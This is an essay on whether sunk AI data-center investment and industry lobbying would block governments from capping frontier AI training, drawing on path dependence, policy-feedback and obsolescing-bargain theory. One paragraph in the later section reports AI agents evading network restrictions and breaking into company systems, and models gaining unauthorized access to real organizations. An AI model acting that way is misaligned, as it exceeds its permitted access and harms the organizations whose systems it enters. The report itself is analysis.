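# Sunk AI infrastructure investment and industry interests as obstacles to later limits on frontier AI

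## What has been spent on AI infrastructure and what limits would affect

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training their successors. That work runs on specialized chips, which companies install in data centers by the hundred thousand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projected in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that worldwide capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. That is almost 1% of world economic output.

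In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that no company could slow down alone (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). Governments could slow them all through limits on frontier AI, which are binding rules that cap, pause or slow the training of more capable models. These limits don't include rules on how people use existing models, such as a ban on AI in hiring decisions. Some people think investment in AI infrastructure will obstruct limits because it ties governments to continued development. Others think those ties are weak, and some think the companies could come to want limits themselves.

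### Spent, committed and announced

Five US companies have committed to pay more than $3 trillion in future years, according to a Bloomberg tally reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The five are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centers). Future lease payments make up $1.3 trillion of the total, and other orders, such as equipment and energy, make up $1.9 trillion. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, a bit under half of it for data center leases that have not started yet. Some of the leases run for 30 years.

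The total is imprecise. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report on the same total, notes that it includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon, which have little to do with data centers. The total also leaves out debt and leases already in effect, and Microsoft's figures for purchases and construction date from the end of June.

Spending to date is smaller. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put it at just over $1 trillion in July, with $745 billion expected for 2026. Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google,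 Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, so their plans amount to a rise of about 80% in one year.

The $410 billion for 2025 has already been spent. Bloomberg's $3 trillion figure covers signed commitments, many of them for buildings and machines that do not exist yet. A spending plan that a company gives its investors is less binding still, because the company can revise it the next quarter. Only money already spent can be a sunk cost, so the largest figures in the news are the least useful for estimating how much money cannot be recovered.

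The categories can differ widely, as they do for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, of up to $517 billion in computing agreements over the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic later filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator, as required to sell shares to the public. An amended version of November 10 listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

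Of the rest, Anthropic owes at least $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). On those terms, capacity that nobody builds should cost Anthropic little or nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the built part "cannot be taken back" and that the rest is priced on the same bet on speed, so the investment will keep the companies from slowing down. Their argument treats built and unbuilt capacity alike. Investors may hate to see an undelivered order canceled, but the steel and chips are still available for other uses.

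Adding the $900 billion to the $3 trillion would count some spending twice, because Anthropic pays rent to Google, and some of Google's orders are for the machines that Anthropic will rent.

### One data center, from land to customer

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held chips equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, the AI chip analysts use as a yardstick, at the end of 2025. Anthropic is the customer. Developers put together such a campus in roughly the following order, though the contracts differ from site to site.

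A developer or cloud company first buys land. The seller is paid and has no further stake in the project. If the project is cancelled, the buyer can usually resell the site, so the loss at this step is small.

The next expense is power. A utility builds a substation and lines, or an energy company builds a plant next to the data center, and the money goes to contractors and equipment makers. The utility recovers its spending from the data center over many years. If the data center closes early and its contract doesn't cover the whole cost, the utility's owners or its other customers pay the rest. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, warns of this outcome, in which investors keep the gains while utilities, public authorities and local communities absorb the losses.

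Then construction firms put up the building and install its cooling and backup power. The cloud company may own the building or lease it from a landlord who has borrowed against the rent. If the building stands empty, a tenant with a long lease bears the loss. If the tenant can no longer pay, the loss passes to the landlord and its lenders.

Chips are usually the largest expense and the first thing to lose value. Normally the chip maker has been paid by the time it delivers, and the buyer carries the risk. But sellers have begun to take back some of that risk to make the sale. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Broadcom, which designs chips, is backstopping a $63 billion chip deal, meaning it has promised to step in if another party cannot pay.

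The AI company is at the end of the chain, renting the machines and selling what they produce. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). The AI company's customers have promised it much less than it has promised its suppliers. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A fall in demand would therefore hurt Anthropic first. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) found in Anthropic's S-1 that some of its suppliers also own its shares or lend to it, so the fall would hurt them too.

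A sunk cost is money already spent that the owner cannot recover by selling the asset or changing its use. If a company buys a chip for $30,000 and could resell it for $12,000, the sunk cost is $18,000.

A quasi-rent is what an existing asset earns above its running cost and its value in the next best use. Suppose the same chip brings in $10,000 a year from a company that trains models, costs $2,000 a year to run, and would clear $5,000 a year after running costs if it served chatbot users instead. The quasi-rent is $3,000 a year. This is the amount that matters politically, because a new rule could wipe out these future earnings, which gives the owner a reason to spend up to $3,000 a year fighting the rule. The $18,000 is lost whatever happens, so a sensible owner ignores it.

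A stranded asset loses its value before the end of its expected life because rules or markets change. For example, a gas plant built to run for 30 years might close after eight because its one big customer leaves. A site can also be partly stranded. Marciniak observes that a data center may stay useful after an AI slump while its processors, power contracts or location lose the value their owners expected.

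Lock-in occurs when earlier choices make it much harder, technically or politically, to change course. It extends beyond any one asset. For example, a county that has hired teachers relying on a data center's property taxes is locked in to a degree, even though it bought no chips.

### What limits would restrict

Proposals for limiting AI differ, but one of the more detailed is an international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses it as the model for asking how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

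The agreement would limit the number of computing operations in any training run. To enforce this limit, states would gather all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers, where devices on the hardware would check for forbidden training. They would track chip production so that new chips go only to monitored sites. They would also restrict research that undermines the limit, such as work on general capabilities or on ways to spread one training run across many small sites. Each state would verify that the others comply.

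Inference, or running a finished model for its users, would stay legal for existing models. Barnett's reason is that training is far easier to police, because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a single cluster of a few chips. However, if someone trained a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, governments would have to monitor inference too, down to small clusters. And if states did not trust each other's monitoring, they might as a last resort switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which would also end the income from inference.

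Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the treaty's compute threshold, slow algorithmic research, or do both. Investors would expect the treaty's limits to tighten over time.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes another way to reach the same goal. Companies would keep their chips running but shift compute away from research that makes models more capable. They would also publish how they divide their compute, and outside auditors would check the figures. In the paper's hypothetical example, that research falls from about 65% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share serving customers grows from 19% to 51%.

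### How much of the business depends on training

Few companies publish the real split. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's filing. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, of which most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Kahn gives $2.4 billion as the cost of serving customers, which would be 27% of that bill. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone. That cannot fit inside an $8.9 billion total, and it probably includes other research costs.)

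Very little of the research compute goes to the final training of products. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a million of them running at 40% of peak would perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a million or more H100s at the end of 2025. The rest of the research compute goes to experiments, generating data and training runs that never become products. A cap on single large runs would therefore idle few chips by itself, but the research restrictions that come with it in Scher and colleagues' plan would affect far more.

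Across the whole industry, the exposed share is smaller. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to uses such as ranking posts and advertisements, to smaller developers, and to open models that anyone can download. If all five divided their compute as Anthropic does, frontier research used at most about a third of the world total. That share may be rising. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing a third faster than the industry, their combined share will double in two and a half years.

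A shutdown and a training cap would therefore do very different damage. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from models it had already trained. A shutdown would end that income at once, while a cap would leave it in place and free research chips to serve customers, if there is enough demand.

A cap would threaten the growth that companies assumed when they signed these contracts. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of Anthropic's obligations fall before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to $68 billion a year, and an operating loss of $567 million. Under a cap, existing models could bring in more revenue as more businesses adopt them, but rivals would also catch up once the frontier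 stopped advancing, and prices would probably fall.

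## The case that investment creates a coalition able to block limits

Some researchers think contracts for AI infrastructure have already created a group of investors, suppliers and officials who would block limits because they would lose so much from them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors' bet on speed keeps even companies that want to slow down from doing so. A company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. They say executives who think the pace is too fast keep going because no company, investor or country can stop the rest, so the argument does not depend on anyone being greedy. Their evidence is the size of the investment commitments, which shows how much investors could lose but not that they have ever overruled a company that wanted to slow down.

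The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, argues that AI companies want to become "too big to fail", like banks that a government will rescue because their collapse would hurt everyone. By early 2025 seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies in which many Americans hold their retirement savings. A fall in AI shares would therefore hurt even people who don't use AI. The institute mainly worries that public support will keep a few companies dominant, but its reasoning also applies to limits on AI, because a government that fears a stock market crash would hesitate to pass a law that might cause one. Yau, Haugen and colleagues add a military reason in *AI First*, a 2026 report for the Climate and Community Institute. They argue that officials treat AI as a race the US must win, which makes the industry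 seem "too strategic to fail".

Barnett argues that investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that capabilities will keep advancing, so a halt would upset their plans even if existing models stayed legal. The people who run AI companies also tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from it. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, as they already do against milder rules, and perhaps to use their AI systems to persuade the public. In one documented case, an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site meant to discredit critics.

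Barnett also thinks that company influence and society's dependence on AI make each other worse, and that company influence makes states more likely to refuse international inspection. Barnett wants governments to act early, but rates company influence as "reversible" and dependence as difficult to reverse, and so does not think lobbying would permanently prevent limits.

### How an early lead can become permanent

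Large industries usually have political influence regardless of their history, so past investment matters in itself only if building a data center now makes a limit harder to pass later. This could happen through increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next step along the same path more attractive.

The political scientist Paul Pierson illustrates path dependence with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball (*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, 2000). Each turn, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of drawing red again is two in three. After a second red it is three in four. By the time the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more changes the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The final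 mix could be almost anything, and the first few draws affect it most.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, used the idea to explain how one technology beats another. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Some buyers naturally prefer one and some the other. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical summary, chance eventually puts one technology so far ahead that every later buyer chooses it, even those who naturally prefer the other. The winner may not be the better technology, and ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily displace it.

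The lesson for AI would be that a modest rule could steer investment away from frontier training if adopted while the industry is small, but might achieve little if adopted ten years later.

### Four sources of self-reinforcement in AI

Arthur identified four conditions that produce increasing returns, and Pierson argues that all four are common in politics. Some of them apply to AI better than others.

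When a project costs a lot to start and little to continue, its owner has a reason to stick with it. AI fits this pattern well, because once a company has bought its chips, another training run costs mainly electricity, staff time and whatever the company could have earned by using the chips for something else. But the company can also use most of those chips to serve customers, so set-up costs tie it more firmly to AI in general than to training more capable models.

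An AI company's engineers learn through practice how to keep a huge cluster running and which experiments are worth trying. Much of that knowledge is useful only if frontier training continues, and it is hard to sell. A researcher whose rare skill is improving frontier models could lose proportionally more from a cap than the owner of the building that houses the cluster.

Some choices are more valuable when others make the same choice. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge when connecting railways use it too. A data center likewise needs a utility that has built the power line, a chip maker with compatible machines and customers whose software relies on the models. As these parties adapt to each other, a limit on one hurts the others. This is the most likely origin of a coalition, because it gives companies that normally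 haggle over prices a common reason to oppose limits. Suppliers that own shares in their customers, as some of Anthropic's suppliers do, have a further financial reason to oppose them.

**Adaptive expectations** arise when people back the option they expect to win, which helps it win. If investors expect no limits, they build, and every finished site makes limits more expensive and therefore less likely. If they expected limits soon, they would build less, or choose sites that could be profitable without frontier training. Similarly, politicians who expect a bill to fail have little reason to anger donors by supporting it. Expectations can change quickly, so this is the least stable of the four.

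Pierson thinks reversing course is harder in politics than in business. Bad laws don't face competition the way badly run firms do, and voters struggle to tell which policy caused which result. Politicians have short time horizons, and they face a limit's drawbacks before the next election but may be out of office before anyone benefits. Most political systems also make it easier to keep a rule than to change it. A formal treaty on AI training, for example, would need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so a coalition that could never win a majority for its own program might still find the 34 senators needed to block it.

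Winners can also change the rules in their favor. For example, a national law that stopped US states from regulating AI would prevent the industry's opponents from seeking limits where they had the best chance of success.

### Evidence from earlier policies

These ideas belong to the study of policy feedback, the effect of a policy or investment on later politics through the interests, resources and expectations it creates. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) describes several cases. After the US Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organized to demand still better ones. The pensions had created a constituency, a group that depended on the policy for income and could act politically to protect it. Housing and transport policies after the Second World War led Americans to invest heavily in suburbs, and those suburbs later restricted what governments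 could do about energy and school desegregation.

Pierson's comparison of pension reform in the US and Britain is more useful because two governments with similar aims faced different commitments. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both wanted to shift pensions toward private saving. US workers had been paying for the previous generation's retirement since 1939. Privatization would have made them keep paying for their parents while also saving for themselves, which made it unthinkable. Britain's earnings-related pension was much younger because successive governments had kept changing course. Thatcher therefore had far fewer promises to honor, and she achieved a major shift.

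The AI buildout resembles Social Security in the United States in that people have made long-term plans around the existing arrangement. But a handful of companies and their lenders made most of the AI commitments, and they have more money per head and far fewer votes than the tens of millions of voters who depended on Social Security.

Pierson also acknowledged that such cases are illustrations. Nobody knew in 1993 how common these effects were, because researchers had mostly studied policies that did create defenders.

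### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a limit on frontier AI would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people and would cost three companies $3 billion each. The public would gain $30 billion and the companies would lose $9 billion. But hardly anyone will spend weeks writing to Congress for $100, especially as they would get the benefit anyway if others did the lobbying. Each company can justify hiring a large team of lobbyists to save $3 billion.

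Someone who believes AI could kill their family has far more than $100 at stake. But one letter from that person changes very little, and people who write none benefit equally from a limit.

Olson's argument explains why industries are powerful, but not why building things makes them more powerful. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris 1995) points out this gap in the usual account of why bad policies survive, such as the claim that farm subsidies last because farmers have organized to defend them. Farmers who can organize well enough to keep a subsidy could presumably have organized to get it in the first place, so something about having the subsidy must change what they are willing to do.

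In a 1999 *American Economic Review* paper, Coate and Morris suggest that the change comes from investment. In their model, a firm can work in either of two businesses, and switching between them costs money. A government policy may favor one of the businesses, and the firm can offer a politician money to adopt the policy.

In a hypothetical example, a firm earns $10 million a year in its current business. In another business, it would earn $14 million with the policy and $5 million without it. Switching costs $3 million in either direction.

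- Before the firm moves, the policy is worth $1 million to it for the coming year. It would earn $14 million, less $3 million for moving, compared with the $10 million it earns already.
- After the firm has moved, the policy is worth $7 million. With the policy it earns $14 million. Without it, the firm would pay $3 million to move back and then earn $10 million.

The firm's stake has risen by $6 million, which is twice the cost of moving. It has already paid for one move and now wants to avoid paying for another.

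The firm's move also makes the politician cheaper to persuade. Suppose the policy costs the public $10 million, and the politician values a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of national wealth. Before the move, adopting the policy would leave the country $9 million poorer overall, so the firm would have to offer $9 million for something worth $1 million to it. After the move, keeping the policy makes the country only $3 million poorer, because dropping it would force the firm to pay for moving back. The firm will pay $3 million to keep something worth $7 million. The policy therefore survives only because it was in place the year before, which would make no difference if moving cost nothing.

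For AI, the favorable policy is the absence of limits. Companies have built data centers because they are free to train more capable models, and they will spend more to keep that freedom now that they have made the investment.

Coate and Morris also apply the model in reverse, to explain how a World Bank loan that requires a government to drop a policy temporarily could end the policy for good. Once the policy is dropped, firms stop making investments that depend on it and lose interest in bringing it back. By the same logic, a temporary cap on AI training might outlast its original term, because companies would invest in other things. This possibility is an argument for early limits, but it may also give companies a reason to fight even a short pause.

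### A data center before and after it is built

A hypothetical site costs $10 billion to build, and its owner expects it to bring in $12 billion in today's money after running costs. If a limit made the site useless for AI, the owner could sell it for $3 billion.

| | Before building | After building |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner has without a limit | $2 billion profit to come | $12 billion in earnings to come |
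| What the owner has with a limit | $0, because the owner does not build | $3 billion from selling the site |
| What the limit costs the owner | $2 billion | $9 billion |
| Value of cutting the chance of a limit by one percentage point | $20 million | $90 million |

Before construction, the owner would spend up to $20 million on lobbying that made the limit one percentage point less likely. After construction, the owner would spend up to $90 million. The site is no more profitable than before, but the owner would lose $7 billion more from the limit because it can no longer recover that much of the construction cost.

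The $9 billion is the site's quasi-rent, added up over its life.

The result depends heavily on several assumptions, including that the limit destroys all the AI earnings. If a training cap instead lets the site serve customers and earn $9 billion, the cap still costs the owner $2 billion before construction, because nobody would spend $10 billion to earn $9 billion. After construction, it costs $3 billion. The value of a one-percentage-point cut in the cap's probability then rises only from $20 million to $30 million. The owner's stake in blocking a limit therefore depends as much on what the limit allows as on what the owner has spent.

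It also assumes that lobbying works. If $90 million of lobbying reduces the chance of a limit by only a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $9 million to the owner, who would be better off not spending the money. It further assumes that the limit would arrive soon after the site opens, because an owner who has already collected most of the $12 billion has much less left to protect.

Finally, the example assumes a single owner. Suppose instead that ten companies each own such a site, and a $200 million campaign would make a limit one percentage point less likely. Together they would gain $900 million, far more than the campaign costs. But each company would gain only $90 million, so none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the other nine pay. Coate and Morris found that firms in this situation can all hold back, so the lobbying fails, or share the cost, so it succeeds.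 AI companies have an advantage because there are few of them and a trade association can collect the money. The largest may not need an association, since a company with three such sites would gain $270 million and could pay for the whole campaign itself.

Coate and Morris make two more assumptions that favor the industry. In their model only the firm can lobby, and they admit that their result depends on this. If the public were organized too, it could outbid the firm for any policy that made the country poorer. They also assume that voters who dislike the policy cannot respond by electing a politician who cares less about contributions.

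### Objections to the theory

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that damaging lock-in is common. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (Margolis and Liebowitz 1995), they distinguish three situations that people often confuse. In the first, the past affects the present but nobody minds, as when a company stays in the town where its founder happened to live. In the second, people make a reasonable choice and regret it after learning something they could not have known at the time. In the third and strongest form, people end up with a bad result that they could have foreseen and avoided. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that this form depends on implausible assumptions, because if a better technology exists, somebody can usually make money by backing it until it wins.

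Pierson replies that this defense works poorly in politics because nobody can patent a better treaty and collect the gains, as an inventor can with a better machine. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves concede that less is known about settings outside markets.

The objection also matters less for AI limits than it first seems, because governments could find limits expensive even if every investor had acted reasonably on what was known at the time. Investments that were reasonable when made but regretted later still create owners with something to lose. The strong form would apply if governments could see now that building will make limits harder, and could cheaply keep the option open, but failed to do so because each waited for the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe roughly this situation when they write that each company and country moves faster than any of them thinks wise.

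A more serious objection comes from political science. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer 2013) argues that scholars have paid too little attention to how fragile inherited policies can be. It discusses two of Barack Obama's main laws, the Affordable Care Act on health insurance and the Dodd-Frank Act on banking. Opponents were still fighting both laws after they passed, and neither had clearly built the support it needed to last. Whether a reform changes later politics is, in the paper's words, "contingent, conditional, and contested".

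*When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study that followed the same Americans over time as the Affordable Care Act took effect, supports the same conclusion. The researchers expected that party loyalty and distrust of government could cancel out the support a policy earns through its benefits, and they found competing effects. They also argue that both burdens and benefits shape opinion. A person who gets a higher electricity bill and no job from a nearby data center has a reason to organize against it.

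The AI buildout has already provoked opposition. Yau and colleagues report that local opposition helped block or stall 48 US data center projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks workers, suppliers and others who depend on AI could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc, but considers an opposing bloc of people who lose jobs or control over their lives equally plausible. Pierson describes an earlier countermobilization, in which US businesses built new lobbying organizations in response to environmental and safety rules in the early 1970s that applied to many industries at once. A buildout that annoys many communities at once could likewise push them to organize. However, people who block a local data center do not necessarily want a treaty on AI training, and a company can often build somewhere else.

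The best statistical evidence on whether policies persist partly supports the pessimists. *How long do policy changes matter?* tracks more than 800 state policies that US voters decided in close referendums since 1900. A proposal that wins 50.1% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.9%, so comparing the two shows the effect of passing. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. But a policy can last because people have invested around it or because everyone has stopped thinking about it, and only the first explanation would support the pessimists' view that AI investment will block later limits. Supporters of limits should also find the result encouraging, since a limit that narrowly passed might last just as long.

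These findings support a weaker claim than many pessimists make. Investment clearly gives owners a larger stake, but whether that stake gives them enough power to block limits depends on how organized their opponents are and what the limits allow.

### What would prove this view wrong

If governments never adopt limits, that alone will not show that investment was the reason, because they might distrust each other's inspectors or think the danger is small. The theory is also hard to disprove. Pierson observes that lock-in often produces no conflict because nobody bothers to propose the alternative, so a believer could count both a lobbying victory and complete silence as confirmation. Better tests compare companies, places and proposals that differ in how much money is at risk.

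If sunk investment drives opposition to limits, companies that own specialized sites should fight limits harder than companies that rent computing power and can cancel cheaply. If software firms with almost no buildings or chips lobby just as hard, hopes of future profit or a belief in AI probably explain the opposition better than sunk investment does.

The theory predicts that legislators will become less willing to support limits after a large data center opens in their district. Researchers can test this by comparing their votes with those of legislators from similar districts where residents stopped a project. If the two groups vote the same way, the data centers have not created the constituency that the theory requires.

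A training cap should also meet much less opposition than a shutdown. If companies spend as much to stop a cap as they would to stop a shutdown, they are probably defending the future growth they hope for more than their existing assets.

The clearest refutation of this argument would be a binding cap on training in a country that hosts a large part of the buildout. The government would have to adopt the cap while construction was still near its peak, with no crash beforehand and no large payments to the companies. Investment might still have made the cap harder to pass, but the coalition would have failed to block it.

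## The case that the lock-in is shallow and can be undone

Governments may still be able to limit frontier AI even if AI investors have a lot to lose. The investors may lack the power to prevent the loss, their growth may turn people against them, a cap may cost them less than they have spent, and the main obstacles to limits may be something other than the investors' interests.

### Owners who cannot leave

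The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a foreign company loses bargaining power once it has built something it cannot move. Researchers call this the obsolescing bargain. According to Eden and Molot, governments offer incentives to a company that is still choosing a site because it has alternatives. After it has invested in assets that suit only one industry, the government can hold those assets hostage. The longer the company stays, the more likely the government is to think it is getting a poor deal. It then imposes more conditions, according to Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2009).

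The owner of the hypothetical $10 billion data center in the previous section expects it to earn $12 billion, so before construction the owner would walk away if taxes and other conditions took more than $2 billion. After construction, selling the site would bring in only $3 billion, so the owner would keep running it unless taxes and other conditions took more than $9 billion. The investment gives the owner a stronger reason to lobby, but it also makes a threat to leave less believable.

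Vernon's idea fits mines and oil fields best. Hajzler (2011) notes in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* that governments have seized foreign investments in mining and petroleum more often than those sectors' share of investment and output would suggest. Researchers have suggested that sunk costs are one reason and swings in mineral prices another. If the price of copper doubles, for example, a government can come to see a tax deal it made ten years earlier as too generous.

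*Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of US manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Bargaining power explained the terms the subsidiaries got, but it did not inherently shift toward the government as it did in mining. One likely reason is that a factory often needs new technology from its parent company, and a government that seized the factory would lose access to that technology.

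The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) applies the obsolescing bargain to data centers and chip plants because they require large investments in particular places. Once the money is sunk, a government can raise a tax rate it had promised to keep low, renegotiate access to land or power, or in extreme cases seize the site. A data center's building and power connection, like a mine, can't be moved. The chips are easier to move, and they age quickly, so a government that treats the owner badly may not get the next generation of chips. In the example above, if the owner could earn $8 billion by moving the chips abroad, the government could take only $4 billion before the owner left.

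Studies disagree about how easily computing can move. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) treats it as transferable between regions and estimates that building where resources are plentiful could relieve more than 95% of the capacity held up by connection delays. Governments would have to remove barriers to data flows and foreign data centers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that power, cooling, reliability and latency (the delay before a distant computer responds) restrict where computing can go. Latency matters less for training than for serving customers, so training, which a cap would target, is easier to relocate.

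People who expect lock-in can point out that companies keep threatening to build the next site elsewhere long after the first is finished. New York has temporarily stopped large new data centers, but investors say that plenty of other states remain open, according to Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks*. The World Bank says that a company's possible withdrawal can influence governments even if nobody mentions it. Investors also have more legal protection than they did in Vernon's day. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that governments can no longer easily renegotiate natural resource contracts because of international investment agreements. But these agreements protect foreign investors, so they would do little for an American company fighting an American law.

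Vernon's theory also concerns foreign companies, whereas the largest AI investors are American companies dealing with their own government, and many of their employees and shareholders vote. A government that raises taxes on a mine still wants the mine to operate. A training cap would reduce a data center's earnings without raising any revenue for the government, so officials willing to tax the data center might oppose the cap.

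The theory therefore gives more support to an international limit than to a national one. If all the countries with large numbers of AI chips adopted the same cap, a company would gain little by threatening to move from one to another. A country acting alone would have power over the sites it already has, but companies could build new ones elsewhere.

### Growth can create its own opponents

In 2015 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described self-undermining feedback, in which a policy's effects gradually build support for changing it. This can happen when organized groups suffer unexpected losses or when people develop workable alternatives. It can also happen when politicians see an advantage in drawing attention to losses, since voters tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain.

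Farmers, fuel producers and environmental groups at first supported European biofuel policy. As its effects on land use and food prices became clearer, some of these supporters turned against it, and the European Union cut back its support for biofuels without ending it.

The AI buildout could lose support in a similar way. Axios reports that the politics of data centers have turned sharply negative, often in both parties, and that the race with China means little to most voters whose electricity bills keep rising. The World Bank describes opposition in Brazil, Mexico, and the Malaysian state of Johor, Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data center hub. Local opposition could become national if, for example, a governor who restricted data centers ran for president and had to defend that position nationwide.

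Progress in AI has also produced critics. More capable models have caused security breaches, and an AI company's own staff are now among those warning about the pace of progress. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

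This can produce a limit on frontier AI only if opponents are organized, blame the race for capabilities and agree on a remedy. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017 largely because they could not agree on a replacement that would keep millions of people insured. Supporters of AI limits are better prepared in this respect, since Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement, but few voters have heard of it.

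A weak remedy can also reduce the demand for a strong one. In late September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the US president in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the accord is voluntary and that its audits affect how much companies do for safety, not how fast they develop AI. If the accord reassures the public anyway, pressure for a cap could fade. A cap could also lose support through self-undermining feedback if it cost more than its supporters had expected.

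### How much value depends on future models

A training cap would leave the income from existing models in place, so the owners of chips and buildings might lose much less than they have spent.

The companies that develop the models are in a different position, because investors have paid for growth. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify their valuations. He used a cautious and a generous set of assumptions:

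- In the cautious case, investors require a return of 15% a year, and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash after taxes and new investment. OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion in annual revenue and Anthropic $1.47 trillion, which means growing by 49% and 41% a year.
- In the generous case, investors require 10% and the companies keep 40%. OpenAI would need $347 billion and Anthropic $386 billion, which means growing by 31% and 23% a year.

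The same assumptions also give the companies' value if growth almost stopped. If revenue grew by only 2% a year from now on and the companies reached their eventual cash margin immediately, each would be worth annual revenue × cash margin ÷ (required return − 2%). For OpenAI in the cautious case, that is $24 billion × 0.25 ÷ 0.13, or about $46 billion. The last row uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and the $2 trillion valuation that some investors expected when it listed its shares.

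| | Valuation | Annual revenue | Value without growth, cautious | Value without growth, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | $46 billion (5%) | $120 billion (14%) |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | $90 billion (9%) | $235 billion (24%) |
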